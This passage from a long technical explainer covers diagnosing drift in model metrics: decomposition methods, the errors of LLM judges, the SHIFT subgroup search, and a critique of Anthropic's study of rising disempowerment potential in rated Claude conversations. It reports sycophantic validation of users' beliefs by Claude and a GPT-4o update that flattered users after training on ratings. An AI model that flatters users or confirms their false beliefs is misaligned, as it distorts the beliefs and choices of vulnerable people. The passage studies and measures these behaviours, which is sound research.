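Leest and colleagues simulated these cases and tried two standard ways of estimating the model's current performance without new labels. Importance weighting gives more weight to old labeled records that resemble the new ones, which suits a change in the users. Optimal transport matches old records with new ones and carries the old labels over, which suits a change in how the pipeline records the same users. This table gives each method's average error in estimating the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1:

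| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records failed to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only when its assumption was right. When the assumption was wrong, or both changes happened at once, the method did worse than assuming that performance had not changed.

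The service therefore needs information about the pipeline as well as the inputs. Useful records include whether each lookup succeeded, how old the stored data was, which version of the code ran, and what the raw data looked like before processing. With these, Leest and colleagues' method asks how the model would have performed on the old, labeled records if today's conditions had applied to them:

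1. Compare the pipeline's records from the two periods to find faults.
2. Reproduce the faults in the old data. If the pipeline now loses the age of 60% of users, delete ages at the same rate and fill the gaps as the live system does.
3. Reweight the old records to match today's users, using only variables that the faults have not affected.
4. Run the model on the result and score it against the old labels.

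Repeating the test without one of the faults gives an estimate of how much a repair would help.

The experiments used twelve public benchmark datasets and three others, on music subscribers, taxi trips and loans. All contained real differences between groups or periods, and the researchers added simulated faults. When data went missing in the music dataset, assuming no change gave an average error of 13.5 percentage points in the estimated accuracy. Importance weighting reduced this to 4.9 and the combined method to 3.0. The combined method was usually the best, but assuming no change gave slightly better estimates of the F1 score on loans with missing data. With four faults at once, the estimates improved as the researchers identified more of the faults.

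A simulation of twelve weeks at the streaming service shows how this could guide repairs. In week 6, many user profile lookups were failing, but fixing them would have improved the model little. An incorrect table of payment types was doing more harm. But the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled for reasons the researchers could not establish.

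These tests assume that the operator has identified each fault correctly. The researchers did not test the effects of a wrong diagnosis or try the method in a live system. The method also assumes that, among users who look alike on the unaffected variables, everything else has stayed the same, including their chance of leaving.

An assistant's stored conversations could become shorter because a bug erases turns, as in Pandey and Singh's gateway, or because users have begun to ask quicker questions. A log of how many turns the system received and how many it kept would distinguish the two causes.

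### What a negative drift test rules out

Suppose the company tests message length, topic, language and platform on 10,000 conversations from each period and finds no significant change. It can rule out a large shift in any one of those variables, but not a small new group of conversations with very bad results. If the judge flags every conversation in the new group, that group needs to be only 0.83% of the traffic to raise the overall rate from 1.4% to 2.22%. A group that small can change the KS statistic by at most about 0.008, well below the significance threshold of 0.019. With a million conversations from each period, the threshold is 0.0019, and the test could detect the group if its messages were unusually long or short.

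A comparison with only the previous week can miss a slow drift, so the company should use a fixed baseline from before the rise.

Other kinds of external drift leave the measured inputs unchanged. One is a concept shift, such as a change in tax law. The change may also be in something important that the company has no data on, like education in the case of the employment model. For an assistant, this could be how much users already know about a subject or what they plan to do with the answer. Checking a few hundred recent answers by hand against current facts would be a better way to detect that the correct answers have changed than any comparison of inputs.

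A drift test can flag a change that the assistant itself caused, so a positive result doesn't prove that the drift is external. For example, if a new release misunderstands more requests, users will send more messages to correct it, and conversations will become longer. The company can reduce this problem by testing only the first message of each conversation, which comes before any of the assistant's answers. Even then, people's past experience with the assistant may affect what they ask. A negative result doesn't rule out a feedback loop, because a loop can work through the training data while users' questions stay the same.

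## Splitting a change by category

A drift test may show that users' topics have shifted, but it doesn't show how much of the rise in the flagged rate comes from that shift. The company can work this out from each topic's share of traffic and flagged rate at the start and end of the half-year. Suppose it sorts all conversations into two topics:

| Topic | Share, week 1 | Share, week 26 | Flagged rate, week 1 | Flagged rate, week 26 |
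|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80% | 70% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Personal | 20% | 30% | 5% | 6% |

The overall rate is the average of the two topics' rates, weighted by their shares. It was 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.4% in week 1 and 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.22% in week 26.

### Mix and rate effects

The mix effect is the part of a change in an overall rate that comes from changes in each category's share of traffic, while the rate effect is the part that comes from changes in the rates within categories.

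If only the shares had changed, the overall rate would have risen by 0.45 percentage points, to 1.85%. If only the rates had changed, it would have risen by 0.28 points, to 1.68%. Together these make 0.73 points, but the actual rise was 0.82. The other 0.09 points exist only because both things happened, so that the extra personal conversations also had a higher flagged rate. In symbols, if a category's share goes from s to s′ and its rate from r to r′, its contribution to the overall rate changes by

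s′r′ − sr = (s′ − s)r + s(r′ − r) + (s′ − s)(r′ − r).

The last term is called the interaction. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for questions such as how much of the difference between two populations' death rates comes from their ages. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, explain that one version of the method reports the interaction separately and another has only two parts. The two-part version gives half of the interaction to each effect, so that

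change in overall rate = Σ (s′ − s)(r + r′)/2 + Σ (r′ − r)(s + s′)/2.

The first sum is the mix effect and the second is the rate effect. For the company they are:

| Topic | Mix effect | Rate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | −0.10 × 0.55 = −0.055 | 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 |
| Personal | 0.10 × 5.5 = 0.550 | 1.0 × 0.25 = 0.250 |
| Total | 0.495 | 0.325 |

About 60% of the rise comes from the growth of personal conversations and 40% from higher rates within topics. Only the total of the mix column is meaningful, because one topic's share can't fall unless another's rises.

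Splitting the interaction equally is a reasonable convention. It gives the same answer as the Shapley method described earlier, which averages over the two possible orders of the changes. An analyst can also report both versions. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) does this for a change in how exposed the jobs in demand are to generative AI, and finds a similar pattern either way.

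Kitagawa later proposed a multiplicative version, according to *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015), a history of these methods. In this version, the ratio of the two overall rates is the product of a factor for mix and a factor for rates. The company's rate grew by a factor of 1.586, which is 1.321 for mix times 1.2 for rates.

The company can do this calculation without anyone reading a conversation, because it needs only the shares and rates, but those figures come from samples. In week 1 the judge flagged 40 of 8,000 coding conversations and 100 of 2,000 personal ones. In week 26 it flagged 42 of 7,000 and 180 of 3,000. With these two weeks alone, the standard error is about 0.045 points for the mix effect and 0.19 points for the rate effect. The mix effect is clearly different from zero, but the rate effect is less than two standard errors from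 zero. Fitting a line to each topic's 26 weekly rates cuts the rate effect's standard error to about 0.086 points, which puts the effect 3.8 standard errors from zero. This assumes that the rates rose steadily and varied around the line only through sampling error.

The mix effect can outweigh an improvement in every category. If the flagged rate had fallen from 0.5% to 0.4% in coding and from 5% to 4% in personal conversations, the same shift in traffic would still have raised the overall rate, from 1.4% to 1.48%. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every category disappears or reverses when the categories are combined. An engineer who saw only the overall rate would conclude that the assistant had got worse, although it had improved on both topics.

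### Equal in points or equal in proportion

Whether the two topics got worse to the same extent depends on how the change is measured. Both rates rose by 20% in relative terms, but in absolute terms the rise was ten times larger for personal conversations (1 percentage point) than for coding (0.1 points).

A change can also be the same size in every category in absolute terms but differ in relative terms. In an example from *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, a treatment raises the average outcome from 5 to 10 in one group and from 15 to 20 in another. Both averages rise by 5, but the first doubles while the second rises by a third. When two categories start from different rates, no rise can be uniform on both scales. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022), in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, state the general rule for epidemiology: if an exposure and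 another variable, such as age, both affect an outcome, the size of the exposure's effect will vary with that variable on at least one of the two scales.

Saying that the rise was the same everywhere therefore means little until the company states the scale, such as percentage points or ratios. The best scale depends on the suspected cause. Suppose a bug spoils the same fraction b of good answers in every topic. A bad-answer rate of r then becomes r + b(1 − r), so every topic with a low rate rises by nearly b. If a release instead makes the assistant 20% more likely to fail wherever it already had trouble, it multiplies those rates by 1.2.

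### Testing for equal change

Sampling error alone will make categories change by different amounts, so the company needs a test of whether the differences are larger than chance would produce. A common choice is the Q test, which medical researchers use to check whether several trials found the same effect. Let d be the change in a category, w one over the square of its standard error, and d̄ the average change weighted by w. Then

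Q = Σ w(d − d̄)².

If the true change is the same in all k categories, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. With two categories, Q exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time.

If the company uses only weeks 1 and 26, the changes are 0.1 points for coding (standard error 0.12) and 1 point for personal conversations (standard error 0.65). Q is then 1.8, so the difference is not significant, even though one change is ten times the other. Fitting lines to all 26 weeks reduces the standard errors to 0.056 and 0.30 and raises Q to 8.7, which is clearly significant. If the company instead compares the logarithms of the rates, which tests whether the rates changed by the same proportion, Q is zero.

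A logistic regression can also test whether the flag rate changed by the same proportion in every topic. The regression uses a conversation's period and topic to predict whether the judge flags it. *Power for tests of interaction* describes how to fit the model with and without a term that lets the effect of period depend on topic, then compare the two likelihoods. The test uses odds, but at rates this low a ratio of odds is almost the same as a ratio of rates.

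A non-significant result often means only that the samples were too small. In the two-week comparison, the 95% interval for coding runs from a fall of 22% to a rise of 85%. These data are consistent with both a uniform rise and many uneven ones. According to training slides from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, the Q test has low power when there are few studies. In another Cochrane presentation, the significance threshold is therefore 0.10 instead of the usual 0.05. According to the same presentation, the test has too much power when there are very many studies and flags small differences.

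*Comparison of three tests of homogeneity of odds ratios in multicenter trials* measured this power in simulations. In one setting where the effect varied between medical centres, the best of its three tests detected the variation 22% of the time with four centres and 36.5% with eight. Suppose the company samples 1,000 of the assistant's conversations in each of ten languages, before and after. If the flagged rate stays at 1.4% in nine languages and doubles to 2.8% in the tenth, the Q test would miss the difference about three times in four.

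To show that a rise is uniform, the company should decide in advance how large a difference between categories would matter, then check that the confidence intervals exclude differences that large. Showing that one language's change is within 0.2 points of the others' would take at least 28,000 conversations in that language from each period.

### How judge errors appear across categories

So far the calculations have treated the judge's flags as correct. A judge's sensitivity is the share of bad answers that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of good answers that it flags. The flagged rate is then

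observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate).

Suppose the judge starts with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.2%. The true rates of bad answers are then about 0.38% in coding and 6.0% in personal conversations. Here is how four separate changes would affect the flagged rates:

| Change | Coding | Personal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50% | 5.00% |
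| Judge's false-positive rate rises from 0.2% to 0.4% | 0.70% | 5.19% |
| A bug spoils 0.25% of good answers at random | 0.70% | 5.19% |
| Judge's sensitivity rises from 80% to 96% | 0.56% | 5.96% |
| Bad answers become 20% more common in both topics | 0.56% | 5.96% |

A higher false positive rate adds nearly the same number of percentage points to every category with a low rate. In relative terms, the same change raises the coding rate by 40% and the personal conversation rate by only 4%, so it looks like a coding problem. Higher sensitivity adds percentage points in proportion to each category's true rate, and so does a real rise of the same proportion in every category.

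The matches in the table follow from how each change affects the flagged rate. If the true rate is r, extra false positives and the random bug both add a constant times (1 − r) to the flagged rate, while extra sensitivity and a proportional rise both add a constant times r. So for either kind of change in the judge, some change in the assistant produces the same pattern, however many categories the company compares. If the judge never gave a false positive, a rise in its sensitivity from 80% to 96% would reproduce the company's figures exactly, raising the flagged rate from 0.5% to 0.6% for coding and from 5% to 6% for personal conversations.

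Even an unchanged judge distorts the comparison. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies Affects Estimation* gives the example of two groups with true rates of 10% and 5%. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the observed rates are 13.5% and 9.25%, so their ratio shrinks from 2 to 1.46. Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, note that ratios are nearly unbiased when false positives are very rare, whatever the sensitivity. This holds only if the error rates are the same in every group. When they may differ, Goldstein and colleagues advise against guessing the direction of the bias and consider it safer to assume by default that the rates differ.

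Language-model judges do have different error rates in different subjects. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had the model Mistral Large judge two smaller models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, on exam questions with known answers. The middle columns of this table show the judge's errors on Qwen. The last two show what a company would have seen if it had replaced Qwen with Gemma:

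| Subject | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Change in true error rate | Change in flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 57% | 5% | −0.3 points | +4.6 points |
| Biology | 40% | 1% | −4.8 points | +12.7 points |
| Law | 34% | 16% | −2.6 points | −2.5 points |
| Engineering | 80% | 35% | −1.2 points | −9.3 points |

Gemma was slightly more accurate in all four subjects, but anyone relying on the flagged rate would have inferred a serious decline in biology and a large improvement in engineering. The judge had not changed, but it made different errors on Gemma's answers. In biology, it flagged 25% of Gemma's right answers, compared with 1% of Qwen's. A second judge also flagged 25% of Gemma's, so the cause may lie in how Gemma wrote its answers. Both judges received the reasoning without the final answer, and some of these flags may have been fair criticism of poor reasoning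 that led to a right answer.

If the company knows the judge's error rates, it can reverse the formula:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explain how to estimate the judge's error rates from a human-labeled sample. The correction becomes unstable when the judge is poor, because its denominator is then close to zero, which magnifies any error in the estimates.

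Fiedler found that correcting both models' biology scores with the judge's error rates on Qwen made Gemma look 33 points less accurate than Qwen, when it was really 4.8 points more accurate. Measuring the error rates separately for each model, on 239 questions, gave an interval for Gemma from 64 points worse to 53 points better. Prediction-powered inference, the approach behind GLIDE, did best. It correctly found Gemma more accurate but put its advantage at about 15 points, roughly three times the true figure. A company that wants corrected rates for each category should therefore label a separate sample for each category and each model version, though the intervals may still be wide where the judge is weak.

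### What concentrated and uniform rises make less likely

Once the company has separated out the mix effect, the pattern of the remaining rate changes makes some explanations less likely:

| Pattern | Less likely explanations |
|---|---|
| Large rise in one category, little change elsewhere | A bug that strikes conversations at random; a judge that became stricter about everything |
| Similar rise in points everywhere | A fault in one topic, language or platform; a law or news event that concerns one topic |
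| Similar rise in proportion everywhere | The same local causes; more false positives; a bug that strikes at random |

Each entry has exceptions. Fiedler's biology result is an exception to the first row, since a judge's errors can be concentrated in one subject. A general fault can also affect one category the most. If the assistant lost access to web search, for example, its answers about current events would worsen far more than its answers about algebra.

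A metric may rise uniformly only because the company's categories don't separate the affected conversations from the rest, as could have happened with the Claude Code bug that affected only idle sessions. The company can reduce this risk by also splitting conversations by how the system handled them, such as by server, length of history and tools used. A program can also search for revealing combinations of categories, such as conversations in Spanish on a phone. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024) describes a method that builds subgroups from combinations of attributes and tracks the model's performance on each over time.

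External drift can be broad too. If users in every country and on every topic learn to give the assistant longer and harder tasks, the flagged rate may rise in every category without any fault in the system. A uniform rise is evidence against a local external cause, such as a tax deadline, but it does little to rule out a general change in how people use the assistant.

A fault that affects every category equally can look uneven because no category's rate of bad answers can exceed 100%. If a fault triples the odds of a bad answer in every category, a rate of 1% becomes 2.9%, nearly three times as high. A rate of 50% becomes 75%, and a rate of 90% becomes 96.4%, a relative increase of only 7%. The judge can lower this ceiling. If it catches 60% of bad answers and gives no false positives, it can never flag more than 60% of a category.

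The mix can also shift inside a category. Suppose personal conversations consist of relationship advice, with a flagged rate of 10%, and hobbies, with a rate of 2%. If relationship advice grows from 37.5% to 50% of personal conversations, the rate for the whole category rises from 5% to 6%, although neither kind of conversation has got worse. With three categories instead of two, the company's rate effect would fall from 0.325 points to 0.075, and the mix effect would rise to 0.745. The size of a rate effect therefore depends on the categories used, and with finer categories, some of it may turn out to be a mix effect.

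### Searching for the subgroup that got worse

Finer categories create a multiple testing problem. Across 40 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%, and the company could easily mistake a false alarm for a concentrated failure.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method that searches for a subgroup on which a model's performance has declined, without this problem. It works on models whose predictions an analyst can check against true outcomes. The analyst first chooses the smallest subgroup size worth finding, such as 5% of the data, and a tolerance, such as a 5-point rise in errors. SHIFT then works in two stages.

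The first stage asks where the model got worse. With R_old and R_new standing for the model's average errors, as in DISDE, SHIFT divides the rise in errors within a subgroup into two parts:

- **Concept shift:** the average of R_new − R_old over the subgroup's new inputs.
- **Input shift:** the average of R_old over the subgroup's new inputs, minus its average over the subgroup's old inputs.

For each part, SHIFT uses some of the data to find the subgroup whose performance seems to have declined most. It then uses the rest to test whether that subgroup's decline exceeds the tolerance. Because the test uses fresh data and only one candidate, the search doesn't add false alarms.

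The second stage tests which variables could explain the decline. For each variable or set of variables, SHIFT estimates how much performance would have changed if only those variables had shifted. If the unexplained part of the decline in any subgroup is significantly above the tolerance, SHIFT rejects the explanation. Otherwise, it keeps the variables as a possible cause for a person to check. A variable can therefore stay on the list just because there was too little data to reject it, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that SHIFT may list more candidates than necessary.

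In one simulation, a concept shift affected 7.8% of the data and lowered overall accuracy by 0.5 points. SHIFT detected it in 56% of runs, compared with 26% and 6% for two general tests of whether distributions differ. When the inputs shifted instead, SHIFT detected the change in 94% of runs and the other tests in 0% and 46%. It was worse at identifying who belonged to the affected subgroup, with 74% accuracy for the concept shift and 42% for the input shift.

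Singh and colleagues also applied SHIFT to a model that predicted which patients would return to hospital unexpectedly. Its accuracy fell by 6.1 points when they moved it from an academic hospital to one that treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. SHIFT found a subgroup, 42% of the new patients, in which accuracy had fallen by 15.4 points. For both kinds of shift, the leading explanation was the number of past emergency visits. The researchers checked how the two hospitals' data had been prepared and found that this number was defined differently in each. After they corrected it, the test for an input shift was no longer significant. Part of the apparent difference between the patients had come from how their records were prepared, as in the music-streaming example.

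Another model predicted who had public health insurance, using census data from Nebraska, and lost 13.7 points of accuracy in Louisiana. SHIFT found a subgroup, about half the people in Louisiana, in which it had lost 19.4 points, and suggested demographic variables as an explanation. The researchers compared three repairs, one of which used only the employment variables that a rival method had picked out. They measured each by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random insured person above a random uninsured one:

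| Model | Everyone | Subgroup SHIFT found | Subgroup that full retraining harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.2% | 59.0% | Not reported |
| Retrained for everyone on all variables | 73.0% | 67.3% | 41.8% |
| Retrained for everyone on employment variables only | 73.0% | 64.9% | Not reported |
| Updated only for the subgroup, on demographic variables | 74.8% | 67.7% | 66.4% |

The targeted update did best in every column, but in the first two columns its lead over the other repairs is within the margin of error. The comparison in the last column also favours the targeted update, because Singh and colleagues searched for people whom full retraining had harmed but did not report a similar search for the targeted update.

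The first stage can handle text if a language model converts it into lists of numbers. Singh and colleagues tested a classifier of toxic online comments that was 1.3 points less accurate on comments mentioning women than on others. SHIFT found a subgroup of at least 5% of the comments in which an input shift had lowered accuracy by more than 5 points. In that subgroup, comments that mentioned women discussed politics, race and identity more often than comments that didn't.

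The company could use SHIFT on its assistant in the same way, but it would need larger samples and, as with DISDE, more reliable labels than the judge's flags. Singh and colleagues recommend at least 100 examples in the smallest subgroup, but that is too few here because bad answers are rare. In a sample of 10,000 conversations, a subgroup of 5% contains 500 conversations and about seven flags, so even if its flagged rate doubled, the change would be less than two standard errors.

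## The rise in disempowerment potential in Claude feedback data

Anthropic has published a real example of a slow rise across many categories at once. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. These became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations that users had rated. Anthropic wrote in its summary of the study that it couldn't pinpoint why.

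### What the study measured

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. A transcript seldom shows what someone really values or does afterwards. The study therefore mostly measures disempowerment potential, meaning signs that a conversation could have such an effect:

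| Potential | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude validates a questionable belief | Claude confirms a delusion or provides fabricated information |
| Value judgment distortion | The user regularly asks Claude to rule on right and wrong | The user leaves moral judgment to Claude systematically |
| Action distortion | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

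The study also rates four "amplifying factors" that may make harm more likely: treating Claude as an authority, being emotionally attached to it, depending on it, and being vulnerable, such as during a personal crisis. The study separately looks for signs of actualized disempowerment, such as a user regretting sending a message that Claude wrote.

Claude Haiku 4.5 first screens out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 then rates the rest. In tests against human labels, the screening kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe rating, and over 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one severity level of the human label.

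In a random sample of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from December 2025, the judge found severe reality distortion potential in 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300. It found moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any kind in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

Because these rates are so low, even rare mistakes by the judge could distort them. A reader of *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, the LessWrong post announcing the study, suspected that false positives alone could exceed 1 in 1,000, in which case all the severe cases could be mistakes. Accuracy to within one severity level is also a loose standard for counting moderate and severe cases. Anthropic puts mild reality distortion potential at about 1 in 60 conversations and moderate at 1 in 245. If the judge wrongly rated a tenth of the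 mild cases as moderate, the combined rate of moderate and severe cases would rise by about a third.

### Fourteen months of rated conversations

Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude.ai conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues could not draw a random sample going back a year. They instead used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which Anthropic stores for up to five years, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. They sampled about 42,857 of these for each month from October 2024 to October 2025 and 6,475 for part of November, for a total of 563,612.

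The same models scored every month's data with the same prompts, which rules out a new version of the judge as the cause of the rise. This was one of the six explanations, and it could have produced the whole rise.

Sharma and colleagues chart the monthly flagged rates but give only a few as numbers. All three kinds of disempowerment potential rose, most sharply after May 2025, though the overall rates stayed below 10%. By November, mild reality distortion potential had reached about 5% of rated conversations and moderate vulnerability about 4%. Signs of actualized reality distortion began to rise around June, reached about 1% in August and then fell part of the way back.

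Sampling noise can't explain a rise of several points. At a rate of 5%, a month's sample has a standard error of 0.11 percentage points, or 0.27 for the short November sample. These figures and the study's confidence intervals rest on the assumption that conversations are independent, but some people probably rated many conversations. Even if that quadrupled the variance, the standard error for a full month would be only 0.21 points.

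The larger problem is that people choose which conversations to rate. In the random sample from December, the judge found mild reality distortion potential in about 1.7% of conversations and moderate vulnerability in about 1.8%. The rates among rated conversations a month earlier were two to three times as high. A sample that differs this much from ordinary traffic can also change when that traffic doesn't, for example because a new group of users starts rating conversations.

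### How much domain mix can explain

High-risk domains, such as mental health and personal relationships, became a larger share of the rated conversations, while software development became a smaller one. This shift alone would have raised the overall rate. Sharma and colleagues therefore combined the six domains with the highest rates and found that the rate within this group had also risen. They conclude that the shift in domains can't fully explain the trend.

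That conclusion is right, but the changing mix of domains could still account for much of the rise. The study doesn't separate the effect of the mix from the effect of changing rates within domains. Doing so would take care, because a conversation can belong to several domains and their shares add up to more than 100%.

The combined figure for the six domains could also rise because the riskiest of them grew fastest, even if no single domain became riskier. An appendix to the study avoids this problem by charting each domain separately, and Anthropic describes the direction as "consistent across domains". But the mix of conversations can also shift within a domain, for example from general questions about anxiety to conversations with people in acute distress.

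Another appendix to the study has indirect evidence about domains outside the six. For each of 20 domains, Sharma and colleagues correlated its monthly share of rated conversations with its monthly flagged rate. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health, whose share was growing, and −0.92 for software development, whose share was shrinking. Both results imply that the flagged rate tended to be higher in later months. The rate therefore probably rose in one of the safest domains as well as one of the riskiest, which makes a cause confined to personal topics less likely.

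Both domains rose, but not necessarily equally. A correlation of this strength could come from a rate rising from 0.2% to 0.4% or from 4% to 8%. Anthropic would have to publish the size of each domain's change, with its margin of error, to claim that the rise was uniform in percentage points or in proportion.

Sharma and colleagues calculated the correlations to see whether domains become more popular as their conversations become more disempowering. The positive values in high-risk domains fit that idea, but any two series that both rise for 14 months will correlate strongly, whatever the reason. The researchers also point out that users could dislike disempowering answers in every domain and still produce this pattern. If they disliked them least in the high-risk domains, those domains would gain share as answers became more disempowering.

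### Changes in users and raters

Vulnerability rose the most of the four amplifying factors. It describes the user's situation, so the rise suggests a change in who was in the sample or in what they were willing to tell Claude. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people's lives may have become harder, users may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude, or more of the people rating conversations may have been vulnerable. The researchers think the first explanation is unlikely to produce such a clear trend.

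Some outside evidence suggests that habits were changing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) said the company was seeing more people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than even a year earlier. Anthropic also reported that growing sign-ups brought more casual users to Claude from around February 2026, although this was after the study's last month.

A change in users could explain much of the rise in disempowerment potential, because conversations with more vulnerable users had higher rates of it. Comparing conversations with the same level of vulnerability over time would test this, but the study reports no such comparison. If the flagged rate stayed flat at each level, the increase in vulnerability would account for the trend, but if it still rose, something else must also have changed. Even a flat result would leave some doubt about the cause, since a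 warmer model can encourage users to reveal more.

Another possibility is that users had fewer ordinary failures to complain about. As Claude got better at coding, for instance, people may have given fewer thumbs-down ratings to broken code. Conversations with disempowerment potential would then form a larger share of the sample without becoming more common. The monthly share of thumbs-up ratings allows a rough check:

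| Month | Thumbs-up | Month | Thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 75.7% | May 2025 | 81.5% |
| November 2024 | 73.4% | June 2025 | 82.3% |
| December 2024 | 72.8% | July 2025 | 83.7% |
| January 2025 | 77.1% | August 2025 | 83.5% |
| February 2025 | 79.4% | September 2025 | 81.2% |
| March 2025 | 80.8% | October 2025 | 83.7% |
| April 2025 | 81.7% | November 2025 | 83.6% |

Suppose the only change between October 2024 and October 2025 was that some thumbs-down ratings disappeared. They would have to make up about 9.6% of all ratings to raise the thumbs-up share from 75.7% to 83.7%. If none of them came from flagged conversations, the flagged rate would grow by a factor of 1.11, for example from 4% to 4.4%. That is small compared with the sharp increase that Sharma and colleagues describe.

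The timing also doesn't fit an explanation based on fewer complaints. The thumbs-up share rose by 8.9 points from December to April and by 2.2 points from May to October, but the flagged rate rose fastest after May. Fewer complaints could still have contributed more than this calculation suggests if satisfied programmers also stopped rating their conversations, since that wouldn't be visible in the thumbs-up share.

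Longer conversations could also explain the rise, and the trend analysis doesn't adjust for length. The judge reads everything up to the rated message, and many of the severe cases had dozens or hundreds of exchanges. If each exchange had a 0.2% chance of triggering a flag, 3.9% of conversations with 20 exchanges would be flagged, compared with 5.8% of those with 30. Longer conversations could therefore raise the rate in every domain, even if none of Claude's individual answers were worse than before.

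### Whether a model release caused the rise

The sharp increase around June 2025 followed the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 on 22 May. Sharma and colleagues note the timing but argue that a release alone can't fully explain the trend, because the rates climbed over several months and a release would have produced an immediate step.

This argument assumes that users switched to the new models quickly. If they switched gradually, the step would look like a ramp, as in a staged rollout. Claude.ai traffic is split between models, and in the December sample about 60% of conversations used Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also released Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 before the end of the study period, which could have added further steps.

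The historical analysis divides the data by month, severity and domain but not by model version, so it can't show whether the rate rose within versions or only because users moved between them. Even with that breakdown, differences between versions could reflect who uses them, because people who want personal advice may choose a different model from people who want code.

The judge may also treat the models differently, as the unchanged judge did in Fiedler's experiment. If the newer Claude models wrote in a warmer or more direct style, Opus 4.5 might have rated more of their borderline answers as moderate. Human labels for a few hundred conversations from each model would show whether this happened.

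Actualized reality distortion declined after August, but the other measures didn't fall back in the same way. This is hard to reconcile with a single cause that raised every measure together. However, actualized cases were rare, with about 430 in August's sample, and their count depends on what users happened to mention before rating a conversation.

### How a release and its users could reinforce each other

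Sharma and colleagues suggest that new releases may contribute to feedback loops by changing who uses Claude, who rates it and how people behave. For example, a model that gives better personal advice could attract people who want such advice. As they get used to it, they might confide more and return with more serious problems. The change would then start on the day of the release and continue for months as people's habits changed. They did not test this idea directly. Researchers would also struggle to follow the same people from month to month, because Anthropic removes user IDs from ratings before using them.

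The study describes a shorter loop within conversations. In most groups of conversations with reality distortion potential, the distortion escalated as the user sought confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user built on the answer. This can make one conversation worse, but it doesn't explain why such conversations became more common from month to month, which would require something to carry over from one conversation to later ones.

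### What the thumbs-up ratings show

Flagged conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation, for all three kinds of disempowerment potential. Training on such ratings could carry the effect into later models and start a loop like the one in the invented example, where each version flattered users more than the last.

The ratings are only moderately good evidence that users prefer these answers. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. Timing also distorts the comparison, because flagged conversations were more common in the later months, when users gave more thumbs-up ratings to everything. If the flagged rate was 2% until May and 5% afterwards, flagged conversations would have a thumbs-up share about 1 point above average even with no advantage in any single month. Sharma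 and colleagues found the same pattern in every domain, but they don't report checking it month by month.

Conversations with signs of actualized value judgment or action distortion received fewer thumbs-up ratings than average, partly because these signs often include regret. Conversations with signs of actualized reality distortion still received more than average, which suggests that users who came to believe something false often didn't realise it.

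A training loop also requires the ratings to be used in training. Anthropic's policy allows it to train models on rated conversations, but this doesn't establish whether these ratings influenced any particular release. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of GPT-4o, alongside other changes. The new version flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI concluded that the ratings had probably amplified the shift, and it began to withdraw the update three days after the rollout finished. This is evidence that ratings can push a model towards flattery, but not of a full loop, which would also require ratings of the flattering model to shape the next one.

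Sharma and colleagues tested part of this route directly for Claude. Companies often train an assistant with a preference model, a second model that scores answers by how likely people are to prefer them. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and selected the answers that a preference model scored highest. If the preference model tended to give disempowering answers higher scores, choosing from more answers should have raised the share of disempowering ones among those selected.

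The share hardly changed. This is evidence against a strong training loop through that preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. It is weaker evidence about training in general, because the prompts were unrealistic, the grader was noisy, and other preference models may behave differently. In some cases, though, the preference model favored the disempowering answer.

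Anthropic also reports that sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, has declined across generations of Claude. Sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude risked distorting users' beliefs. If users' ratings of each model had taught the next to be more sycophantic, sycophancy should have increased. The decline doesn't rule out a feedback loop in other behaviour, such as making decisions for users who ask Claude to.

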